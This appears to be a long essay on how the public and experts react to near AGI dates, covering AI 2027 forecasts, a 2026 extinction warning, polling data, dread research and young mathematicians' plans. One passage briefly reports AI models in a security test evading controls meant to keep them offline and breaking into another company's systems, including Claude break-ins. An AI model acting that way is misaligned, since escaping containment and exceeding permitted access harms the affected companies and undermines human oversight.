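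*Prophecy Fails Again* (Hardyck and Braden, 1962) describes another reaction, that of members of an American church who spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. They came out with their faith intact but made no effort to convert anyone. So committed believers may abandon a failed date or explain it away, and it's hard to predict which they will do. By contrast, forecasters who give AGI a 50% chance by some year have already said that the year may well pass without it, though most of the public hears only the year.

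### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027* may soon show how the public reacts when a predicted date passes, since the year in its title begins in less than a month. The scenario, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI becomes good enough to speed up its own development. They wrote two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown", and drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wanted to predict the future as accurately as possible, and hoped that concrete claims would let readers judge years later who had been right.

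AI 2027 reached people who rarely read AI forecasts. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Eli Lifland, one of its authors, thought it got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best 10% of cases. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he described the response as mostly positive, even from some people who thought the scenario was wrong. He was glad that many readers now believed AGI could arrive quickly. But partly because of the title, they focused on the date more than the authors had expected, and some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median forecast.

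For Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, 2027 was only the most likely year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces their median forecasts over several years, though the 2018 figure is a rough reconstruction from another forecast.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
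| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Only the last part of this history made newspaper headlines. In a typical story, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, complained that several articles compared its old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Some also gave Lifland's later dates as Kokotajlo's, because the group's website displayed Lifland's figures by default. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years since the scenario was published, after moving earlier by more than forty years between 2018 and the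 end of 2022.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimating in February that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, about 1.75 to 2.75 years after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 moves this period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028.

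By then their forecasts were moving earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a leading AI company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved their dates slightly earlier still.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. In August, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will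 beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. This forecast replaces the more cautious one that Ord used as his example.

Someone who followed this through headlines would have seen 2027 in April 2025, a delay in January 2026, 2040 in July and 2027 again in November. The 2040 date came from the group's proposal to hold superintelligence back until then, and wasn't a forecast. Careful forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, and these forecasters published their reasons each time. But a casual reader could easily take the changes as a sign that nobody knows anything, or that the dates are marketing.

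### Forecasts that were too slow

Failed predictions that AI would advance quickly are easy to remember, but over the past 18 months the opposite mistake has been more common. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but were still too slow. The leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, though only slightly. These are some of the forecasts he checked:

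| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
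| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

On both tests, Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters. He also considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then.

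Todd's rule of thumb is that if a company leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, AGI "in two years" would mean two to six years, which is still near. Nobody knows whether it holds, because forecasting AGI involves many more unknowns than forecasting next year's test scores.

Todd's scoring has other limits. Most of the measures he chose are test results and revenue, where progress has been especially fast, and 18 months is a short time. The misses also aren't independent. Todd says his own early forecasts were too low largely because he wasn't sure in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, and one such misjudgment could make dozens of forecasts too low at once. A slowdown over the next 18 months could make the same people look too optimistic.

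Still, the instinct to expect continuity can be badly wrong. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy", but little more than a year later, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

People have been right to doubt near dates for mass job losses, such as predictions that AI would empty hospitals and law offices of staff by 2026, even though recent forecasts about what AI can do deserved more belief than they got. People usually hear a forecast of AGI by 2030 as a claim about both capabilities and jobs, but most can check only the part about jobs for themselves, by going to work.

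## What happened when a warning of extinction within ten years reached millions of people?

After two researchers at Anthropic, one of whom had just resigned, gave the warning in September 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But many had said something similar before the warning, and we can't tell from the polls whether its near date affected anyone. Menon and Zhang's participants read their dates in a short text and answered questions immediately, whereas the public heard a near date on the news for weeks, along with many other things.

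### A resignation and a reply

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, when a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He added that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over.

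Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want), replied 83 minutes after that last sentence appeared. He agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which reproduces the posts, shows that by 10 September Hubinger's reply had 40 million views and Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade had 24 million.

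Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views that week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. One person can account for several views, and X has users all over the world, so the figure doesn't show how many Americans read the post. Television probably reached many of those who didn't. By Wednesday night Coxon was on CNN, saying that today's models frightened him less than the idea of AI making itself more intelligent. The same day, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate.

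The predicted dates then got closer. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post on the coverage, reports that when the BBC asked Coxon for a timeline on Saturday, he gave two years as the worst case, and six months to a year in one scenario involving swarms of AI agents. Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown the same day, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed it. President Trump had already told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction, and he soon began calling the fears a hoax.

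Coxon's first posts gave a date without a probability, and Hubinger's probability was for a later date. A listener who combined them would think there was a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which neither had said. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by September 2030. For a 30-year-old American, that would still be about seven times the ordinary chance of dying by then. Someone who believes superintelligence is several years off would put most of the danger later.

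### Alarm, advertisement or distraction

People disagreed immediately about how to take the warning. Axios wrote that people outside the AI companies were hearing it as a safety alarm, and compared Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison conveys how bad a 10% risk is, but is less helpful for understanding where the number comes from. Aircraft engineers can base their estimates on millions of flights, while nobody has built a superintelligence, and Axios notes that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

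Others thought the warning was an advertisement. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion, and a warning that its product could end the world also suggested that the product was powerful. But Coxon had given up his job, and "we have no plan" is a strange thing to tell investors. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo doubted that he and his colleagues would do so once the shares were on sale, and he gave up nothing by making the promise. Still, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

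These people probably meant what they wrote, but they could still be wrong. Zeteo's nine examples also don't show what most AI researchers think, because a list of people sounding the alarm leaves out anyone who considers the danger negligible. Even among the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has spent years presenting its engineers as geniuses whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seems to believe this itself. In his view, journalists therefore assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, and hardly examined where the claims came from. This is a fair criticism of the coverage, but it doesn't settle whether the claims are true, since people can be right about a danger even if they are too impressed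 by their own work.

Security specialists had a different objection, which treats the real threat as already present and much smaller than extinction. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Peter Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, quotes Artem Dinaburg of the firm Trail of Bits, who regards such cases as security incidents that better practice could help prevent.

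Dinaburg doesn't claim to know what comes next, though, and he admits that alignment looks harder than his work. Coxon had also cited the Hugging Face breach as one of his reasons for speaking out, so the two sides were partly arguing about what the same event meant. In July, Anthropic blamed three break-ins by its Claude models mainly on operational mistakes, but that September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

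Talk of extinction didn't stop the public from worrying about more ordinary dangers. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure, but the result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about existential risk don't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms.

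More Americans thought the warnings were sincere than thought they were marketing. Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. Yet Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible because people often believe someone they distrust when he admits something that makes him look bad. Distrust of the companies may also have made the admission more frightening.

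### Did more people come to fear extinction?

Journalists described a surge of fear after the warning. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported one on 15 September, and three days later *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered Politico's poll. Polls since October 2025 did have higher numbers after the warning than before it, but no two used the same question. The March poll was part of a broader YouGov survey about technology.

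| When | Pollster | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | YouGov, for Yahoo News | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain (registered voters) | AI is likely to drive humanity extinct | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First, for Politico | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
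| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The table doesn't establish that the warning changed public opinion, though it may have. SmarterArticles, which also gives the details of the Yahoo poll of 1,770 adults, concludes that the week of the warning "did move the numbers". But the polls from October 2025 and from May and June 2026, all before the warning, also asked whether extinction was likely, and their results are 26 points apart. Public opinion probably didn't become that much calmer in between. Differences in wording, answer options and samples could easily account for the gap between the Yahoo and Politico results, which is only ten points.

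Someone who accepts Hubinger's lower limit, a 10% chance of extinction, should tell Yahoo's pollster that extinction is unlikely. She could also tell Politico's that there is a moderate risk, and Quinnipiac's that she is very concerned. If his post had raised her estimate from 1% to 10%, the Yahoo question would not have detected that large change. She could also have held the same view since 2023 and still be counted among the worried 63% in September.

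Questions about concern are also ambiguous. A person who says she is very concerned about extinction may mean that she thinks it might well happen, or that it would be terrible if it did. Quinnipiac's question was about whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easier to agree with than a claim that they will end it.

In Politico's poll, 17% of adults thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, a far stronger claim than anything Coxon or Hubinger had written. Landymore reports that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to give this answer. Another 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, while 22% thought it was very small or absent. Some of the 17% may really be that pessimistic, but others may have picked the top of the scale to show that they felt strongly.

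### The questions that pollsters repeated

Repeated questions are better evidence, and the clearest one shows no effect. In March, Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports. In September, the figure was 53%. Opinion had therefore soured considerably before the warning and changed little afterwards. The figure for a similar Gallup (2026) question also rose before September, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

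The warning may still have affected people. Someone can become much more afraid of extinction and still find AI useful for homework or a tax return, so a question about daily life may not detect the change.

Polls on the speed of AI development don't show a jump either. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll from October, a month after the warning, in which the figures were 64%, 27% and 8%. The lower share saying "too fast" probably reflects slight differences between the two pollsters' samples. A Fox News poll from January, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the share saying "too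 quickly" at 59%. If the warning had convinced tens of millions of Americans that AI was moving too fast, October's figure should probably have been higher than May's.

Since 2023, YouGov has asked people several times how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of more than 20,000 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in a smaller YouGov (2023) survey that November, and 43% again in June 2025.

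Opinion then divided along political lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 61% and 44%. Since the overall figure hadn't risen by June 2025, most of the increase among liberals probably came in the following fifteen months. The warning came in that period, but so did the Hugging Face breach, rapid progress in AI, and arguments over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Axios thinks those arguments had turned many Americans against AI long before they heard about extinction.

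The date doesn't easily explain the lack of change among conservatives, because everyone heard the same one. Trump's dismissal may have influenced his supporters more than the researchers' warning did, though some of the divide already existed. In the March survey about technology in general, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that it would end the human race. Still, 60% of Trump voters in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 70% of Harris voters.

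Some polls suggest a faster change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found growing worry in a poll with The Economist on 18 to 21 September. Its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reached a similar conclusion about Britain after that month's warnings. So the warning may well have raised concern about AI's risks for at least a few weeks. But concern was already rising, and these polls can't separate the warning's effect from that longer rise.

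### Wanting to slow AI but not stop it

Public support for strict rules was already high when Coxon resigned. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 80% of voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll favoured developing AI carefully, while 20% preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 77% considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. When so many people already agree, even a very persuasive warning can't add many more supporters. It could make people who already agree care more about the issue, but these questions weren't designed to measure that.

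After the warning, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac found similar views, with 47% wanting AI companies to slow down and 30% wanting them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Together they make up 77%, close to the 80% who had preferred a careful approach in December.

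Support might seem to have collapsed if we look only at polls about a pause. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. In September 2026, 48% of Politico's respondents favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found 30% in favour of a pause.

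The polls' different answer choices explain this better than a change in opinion does. The Future of Life Institute's respondents could support both a pause and slow, heavily regulated development, and more than a third of them must have done so. Politico's respondents had to weigh a pause against the benefits of more advanced AI. Quinnipiac's could choose a slowdown instead of a pause, and most of those who wanted slower development did. Many Americans seem willing to accept a pause but would prefer something milder, so campaigners can honestly cite majority support for a pause while opponents honestly cite a poll showing only minority support.

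Quinnipiac's poll also shows that worry and policy support can differ widely. Since 73% were concerned about human survival and only 30% wanted companies to stop, at least 43% of adults were concerned but didn't choose to stop. Their answers may still be consistent if they hope for cures from AI, fear that China will overtake the United States, or think that safety tests would be enough. In the same poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so at least 13% of adults backed the standards without being concerned about survival.

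Political allegiance seems to affect people's views on AI policy at least as much as their level of worry. Harris voters were ten points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 14 points more likely to favour a pause (58% against 44%). Among Trump voters, 40% wanted development to continue, almost as many as wanted to pause it. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, but many people who accept the danger still disagree about what to do. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so a worried voter may not know whom to support.

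### What the episode can show about dates

The warning combined a near date with a probability, the death of everyone on Earth, and the testimony of people who had built the technology. It also came two months after a real break-in, and within days the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown. Any of these could have frightened people. No comparison group of Americans heard the same warning with a date of 2076, so even a sharp rise in fear between 7 and 15 September would not have shown that the date caused it.

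Earlier warnings had some of the same elements, so they offer a rough comparison. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement mentioned extinction but no date. *AI 2027* put a possible extinction only a few years away. In 2025 Amodei, who had more authority than Coxon, told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Ball points out that warnings like these had been around for years, and wonders why a junior researcher's posts had such an impact. He guesses that they may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about AI.

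*AI 2027* gave a near date but did not cause a panic in 2025, which suggests that a near date is not enough on its own. The evidence is weak, because luck strongly affects what spreads online and a long written scenario is harder to share than a sentence. The resignation, or a serving employee's immediate agreement, may have helped to make September different by making a near date easier to believe. Menon and Zhang's participants read about unnamed experts, so they could dismiss the forecast of 2026 without having to explain why a man had given up his job over it.

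Pollsters could have learned more by asking when people thought the danger would come. Politico's question was about "someday", and none of the autumn results described here gives a share for the next ten years. Rethink Priorities had asked about both ten years and fifty in April 2023, and repeating those two questions would show whether people had accepted the near date. If the warning mainly brought people's expectations forward, the share who thought extinction likely within ten years should have risen towards the share for fifty. If it mainly convinced people who had never taken the danger seriously, both shares should have risen. If it only made people more upset about a danger they already believed in, both could have stayed the same.

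Even that would describe what people believe without isolating how the date affects their worry. To test this, a researcher could show participants Hubinger's post, randomly assigning half of them a version that says "the next fifty years" instead of "the next decade", and keep the 10%, the speaker and the deaths the same. But many Americans now know the original, and some would notice the change. It would be better to attribute the forecast to an unnamed safety researcher and ask participants at the end whether they had heard of Coxon or Hubinger.

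## How do people feel and act once they believe AGI is close?

People who believe AGI is close describe feelings that range from grief to excitement, and some have already changed their work. It's unclear how common each reaction is, because most of the evidence comes from people who chose to write about their feelings or answer a survey about AI. The best figures are for young mathematicians, who in 2026 saw AI begin to solve the kind of problems they were training to solve. Bond markets are less direct evidence, since investors who expected AGI soon should be less willing to save.

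### Grief, urgency and excitement

*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) is mostly about grief. Romero expects people to leave mathematics to machines soon, and finds it "profoundly sad" that young mathematicians may lose a future they have spent years working towards. He thinks the same will happen in other professions.

Some people respond by hurrying. In November 2026, a number theorist at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that a proof would come around 2050. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem alone for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript at almost the same time.

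Other people are both excited and worried. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) fears that AI will irreversibly destroy things mathematicians should protect. He also calls it a "fantastic tool" for someone at his stage of his career, and has used it to prove new theorems, write software and proofread exams.

Fatalism is harder to find in public writing, perhaps because people who have given up have little reason to publish. The psychology professor who joined the discussion of Scott Alexander's post suspected that people who accept the danger can become fatalistic, but he had no data. At the other extreme, in *VET*, a paper on how people talk about AI, Morris (2026) cites the case of a person who attacked the home of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. Morris warns that stories of doom might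 inspire such violence, though a single attack doesn't show how most believers behave.

Surveys reach a wider range of people but rarely identify those who expect AGI soon. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes a June 2023 study of 402 paid online volunteers, most of whom disagreed with statements like "I worry that AI will take over the world". Those who were lonelier or more prone to negative emotions tended to view AI's impact less favourably. Some of the dread among people who expect AGI soon may therefore come from temperament, and they might feel nearly as anxious about a later date. But the study didn't ask about dates, and some participants had just spent ten minutes or more talking to a chatbot, which may have affected their answers.

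### Why some people would rather get it over with

Waiting for something bad is unpleasant in itself. In *Neurobiological substrates of dread* (2006), the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they waited for an electric shock. Some participants dreaded the wait so much that they chose a stronger shock sooner over a weaker one later. Activity in part of the brain's pain network rose at a different rate in these "extreme dreaders" than in the other participants, even when they had no choice to make.

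Dread can make people want to get pain over with, whereas someone who only discounted the future would put it off for as long as possible. *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2013) tested how dread changes with the length of the wait by giving 35 people choices between different numbers of shocks at different times, up to about 15 minutes away. On average, participants chose the larger number of shocks about a third of the time. Eight people always took the earlier shocks, however many there were. Most of the others either grew keener to get the pain over with as the delay increased or chose fewer shocks regardless of timing, but four preferred to put it off. Another 30 people made similar choices about imaginary dental appointments up to eight months away. On average, a longer wait made the prospect of pain worse, but each extra delay mattered less.

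The results fit a model in which dread grows as the pain approaches. The total burden of a future harm is then its discounted weight plus all the dread felt while waiting. Suppose the yearly discount rate is r, and dread accumulates at a yearly rate of a times the harm's discounted weight at that moment. The total burden of a harm D years away is then e^(−rD) + (a/r)(1 − e^(−rD)) times that of the same harm today. The table applies this formula to AGI, with r at 5% and invented levels of dread.

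| Yearly cost of dread (a) | Full cost of a harm in 2030 | Full cost of a harm in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 18% |
| 3% | 93% | 67% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 7% | 107% | 133% |

Without dread, this person would much prefer the harm to come in 2060. When a equals r, dread cancels discounting and she has no preference between the dates. With any more dread, she would prefer 2030.

But this counts her dread over the whole wait. Her dread this week is still about four and a half times as strong for 2030 as for 2060, because it depends on how close the harm is now. Dread could therefore explain why someone has no preference between the two dates, but not why Menon and Zhang's participants reported similar levels of worry whichever date they read.

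Wanting to get something over with also makes most sense if you expect to live on afterwards. A translator who is sure that AI will take her job may want it to happen soon, so that she can start again at 40 instead of 50. An earlier extinction would end her dread too, but she would lose the years she could have lived before a later one.

Uncertainty can make waiting worse. In *Dread of uncertain pain* (Huang, Shang and colleagues, 2017), people saw signals that were followed by a shock always, never or half the time, and the signals followed by a shock half the time caused high anxiety. The experiment varied whether the shock came, not when, but it suggests that someone who doubts AGI will arrive could find the wait more stressful than if she were sure, even if she sensibly gives AGI less weight in her plans.

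### When fear leads to action

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain when frightening messages work. In this model, people first judge how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or unlikely, they ignore the message. Otherwise, their response depends on efficacy, the belief that something can be done about the threat and that they can help do it. People with high efficacy try to reduce the danger, while those with low efficacy try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message is manipulative.

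*A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong threats changed behaviour most when people also had high efficacy, meaning they believed they could do something effective about the threat, and caused the most defensiveness when they didn't. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reanalysed a much smaller set of experiments that had varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, and found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

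The largest review supports only part of Witte's model. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. Messages that also told people what they could do worked better, as Witte would predict, but the review found no circumstances in which fear backfired. People who doubt they can reduce a threat may become defensive without behaving any worse than if they had never heard the message.

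Most of this research is about health, where a frightened smoker can at least try to quit. Nobody can stop AGI alone, so people probably feel less able to do something about it to begin with.

A nearer date should make the threat feel greater but leave time for fewer responses. A 25-year-old who expects AGI in 2060 can retrain as a safety researcher and have a whole career before it arrives. If she expects it in 2030, she may not finish her doctorate in time. On Witte's model, the date that prompts the most action should therefore be close enough to frighten people but distant enough for them to prepare. No experiment has tested this for AGI, and that date would depend on the action, since writing to a representative takes much less time than retraining.

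The September 2026 warning was at first high in threat and low in efficacy, because Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet. A few days later, Amodei called for a slowdown, which gave the public something to support, although only companies and governments could carry it out.

### Young mathematicians who may leave

Three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, collected the clearest figures on changed plans. In autumn 2026, they ran an anonymous survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions. It asked whether their chance of staying in academic mathematics had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months", when AI had made rapid progress on open problems. The table combines figures from Romero and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

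| Subject | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a post that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

These answers probably overstate how many will leave. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts towards the 70% just as much as someone who has started applying for jobs at banks. According to Radar Digital, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but no more than 8% had decided to do so.

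People who were upset about AI may also have been more likely to respond. The survey was voluntary, and DeepTech reports that it began as a small departmental questionnaire for a letter about the problems AI was causing. On the other hand, respondents answered before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, so a survey now might get gloomier answers.

Young American researchers might leave academia for reasons besides AI. The economist Raffaella Sadun says in Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) that uncertain research funding was affecting postdocs' decisions. Her team contacted more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdocs from biomedical labs to ask how likely they were to stay. Funding worries may well affect mathematicians too, but they began long before the summer, so they don't easily explain why so many people's chances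 of staying had just fallen.

Older mathematicians seem less troubled. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and was surprised to find many of them optimistic about AI's effect on their own work in the near future. The sample was small and informal, but the two results are compatible, because AI could help a professor with a permanent job prove more theorems while making it harder for her students to find permanent jobs.

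Some mathematicians had already changed their behaviour, which is stronger evidence than their plans. DeepTech reports that more than 60% of those who used AI for research paid for it themselves, and that about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on it. It attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind. Others had stopped talking about unfinished work in case a colleague used AI to solve the problem first. One respondent described a visitor who learned about a problem the group was working on and came back with an AI-generated proof.

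The survey didn't ask the mathematicians for an AGI date, so it doesn't show how people respond to one. They were reacting to what AI could already do in their own field, whereas Menon and Zhang's participants read a prediction about many professions when AI had barely affected most of them.

### Education, savings and children

Morris warns that predictions of very rapid progress may encourage people to take risks with their savings, education and jobs. She offers no figures on how many do so, and reliable data on people who expect AGI soon are hard to find.

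Research on illness shows that people invest less in their future when they expect a shorter life. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews several examples. Huntington's disease cuts life expectancy to about 60, and people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study there, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live.

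These people had strong evidence about their own life expectancy. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 has only a disputed forecast, so she has more reason to hedge. Some people who expect AGI soon plan for only one to three more years of useful work and drop projects that would take longer to produce results, but they keep enough money in case they are wrong. Others think humanity will survive only if it halts AI for a long time, so they plan for the fairly ordinary life they would have in that case.

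Believing AGI is close could lead people to save more or less. People who expect AI to kill them or make them rich have less reason to save, but those who expect it to take their jobs have more. Decisions about children are just as hard to predict. One couple might decide against having a child who could die young, while another might have one sooner because time seems short. There seems to be no good evidence on which reaction is more common.

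### Why belief in AGI should raise interest rates

Chow and colleagues argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be much higher. People who expect AI to make everyone rich soon have little reason to save, and people who expect it to kill everyone soon have even less. In both cases people would save less and borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer more interest.

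The standard formula for the real interest rate, r, is r = ρ + g/σ. Here ρ is people's impatience, including the yearly risk that they will die, and g is the growth rate of consumption. σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a real rate of 31%.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to lend $100 for a year. She values a dollar next year about 1% less because she has to wait for it, and about another 1% less because she expects to be 1% richer by then. She therefore wants back 100 × 1.01 × 1.01, or about $102. If she expects AI to make her 30% richer, she wants 100 × 1.01 × 1.30, or about $131. If she expects ordinary growth but a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before the loan is due, she wants 102 ÷ 0.9, or about $113.

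Long-term rates rise much less when investors are unsure. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that growth will jump to 30% a year in ten years, and that otherwise it will stay at 1%. By the same formula, the 30-year real rate would be about 2.7%, compared with 2% if they ruled AI out. A 30-year bond would be almost worthless to people if growth took off, but it would keep its usual value in the other 80% of cases. At a 50% chance, the rate would be about 4.3%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident AGI is coming soon, but weak evidence that they rule it out.

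In an earlier online version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate was 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in Britain.

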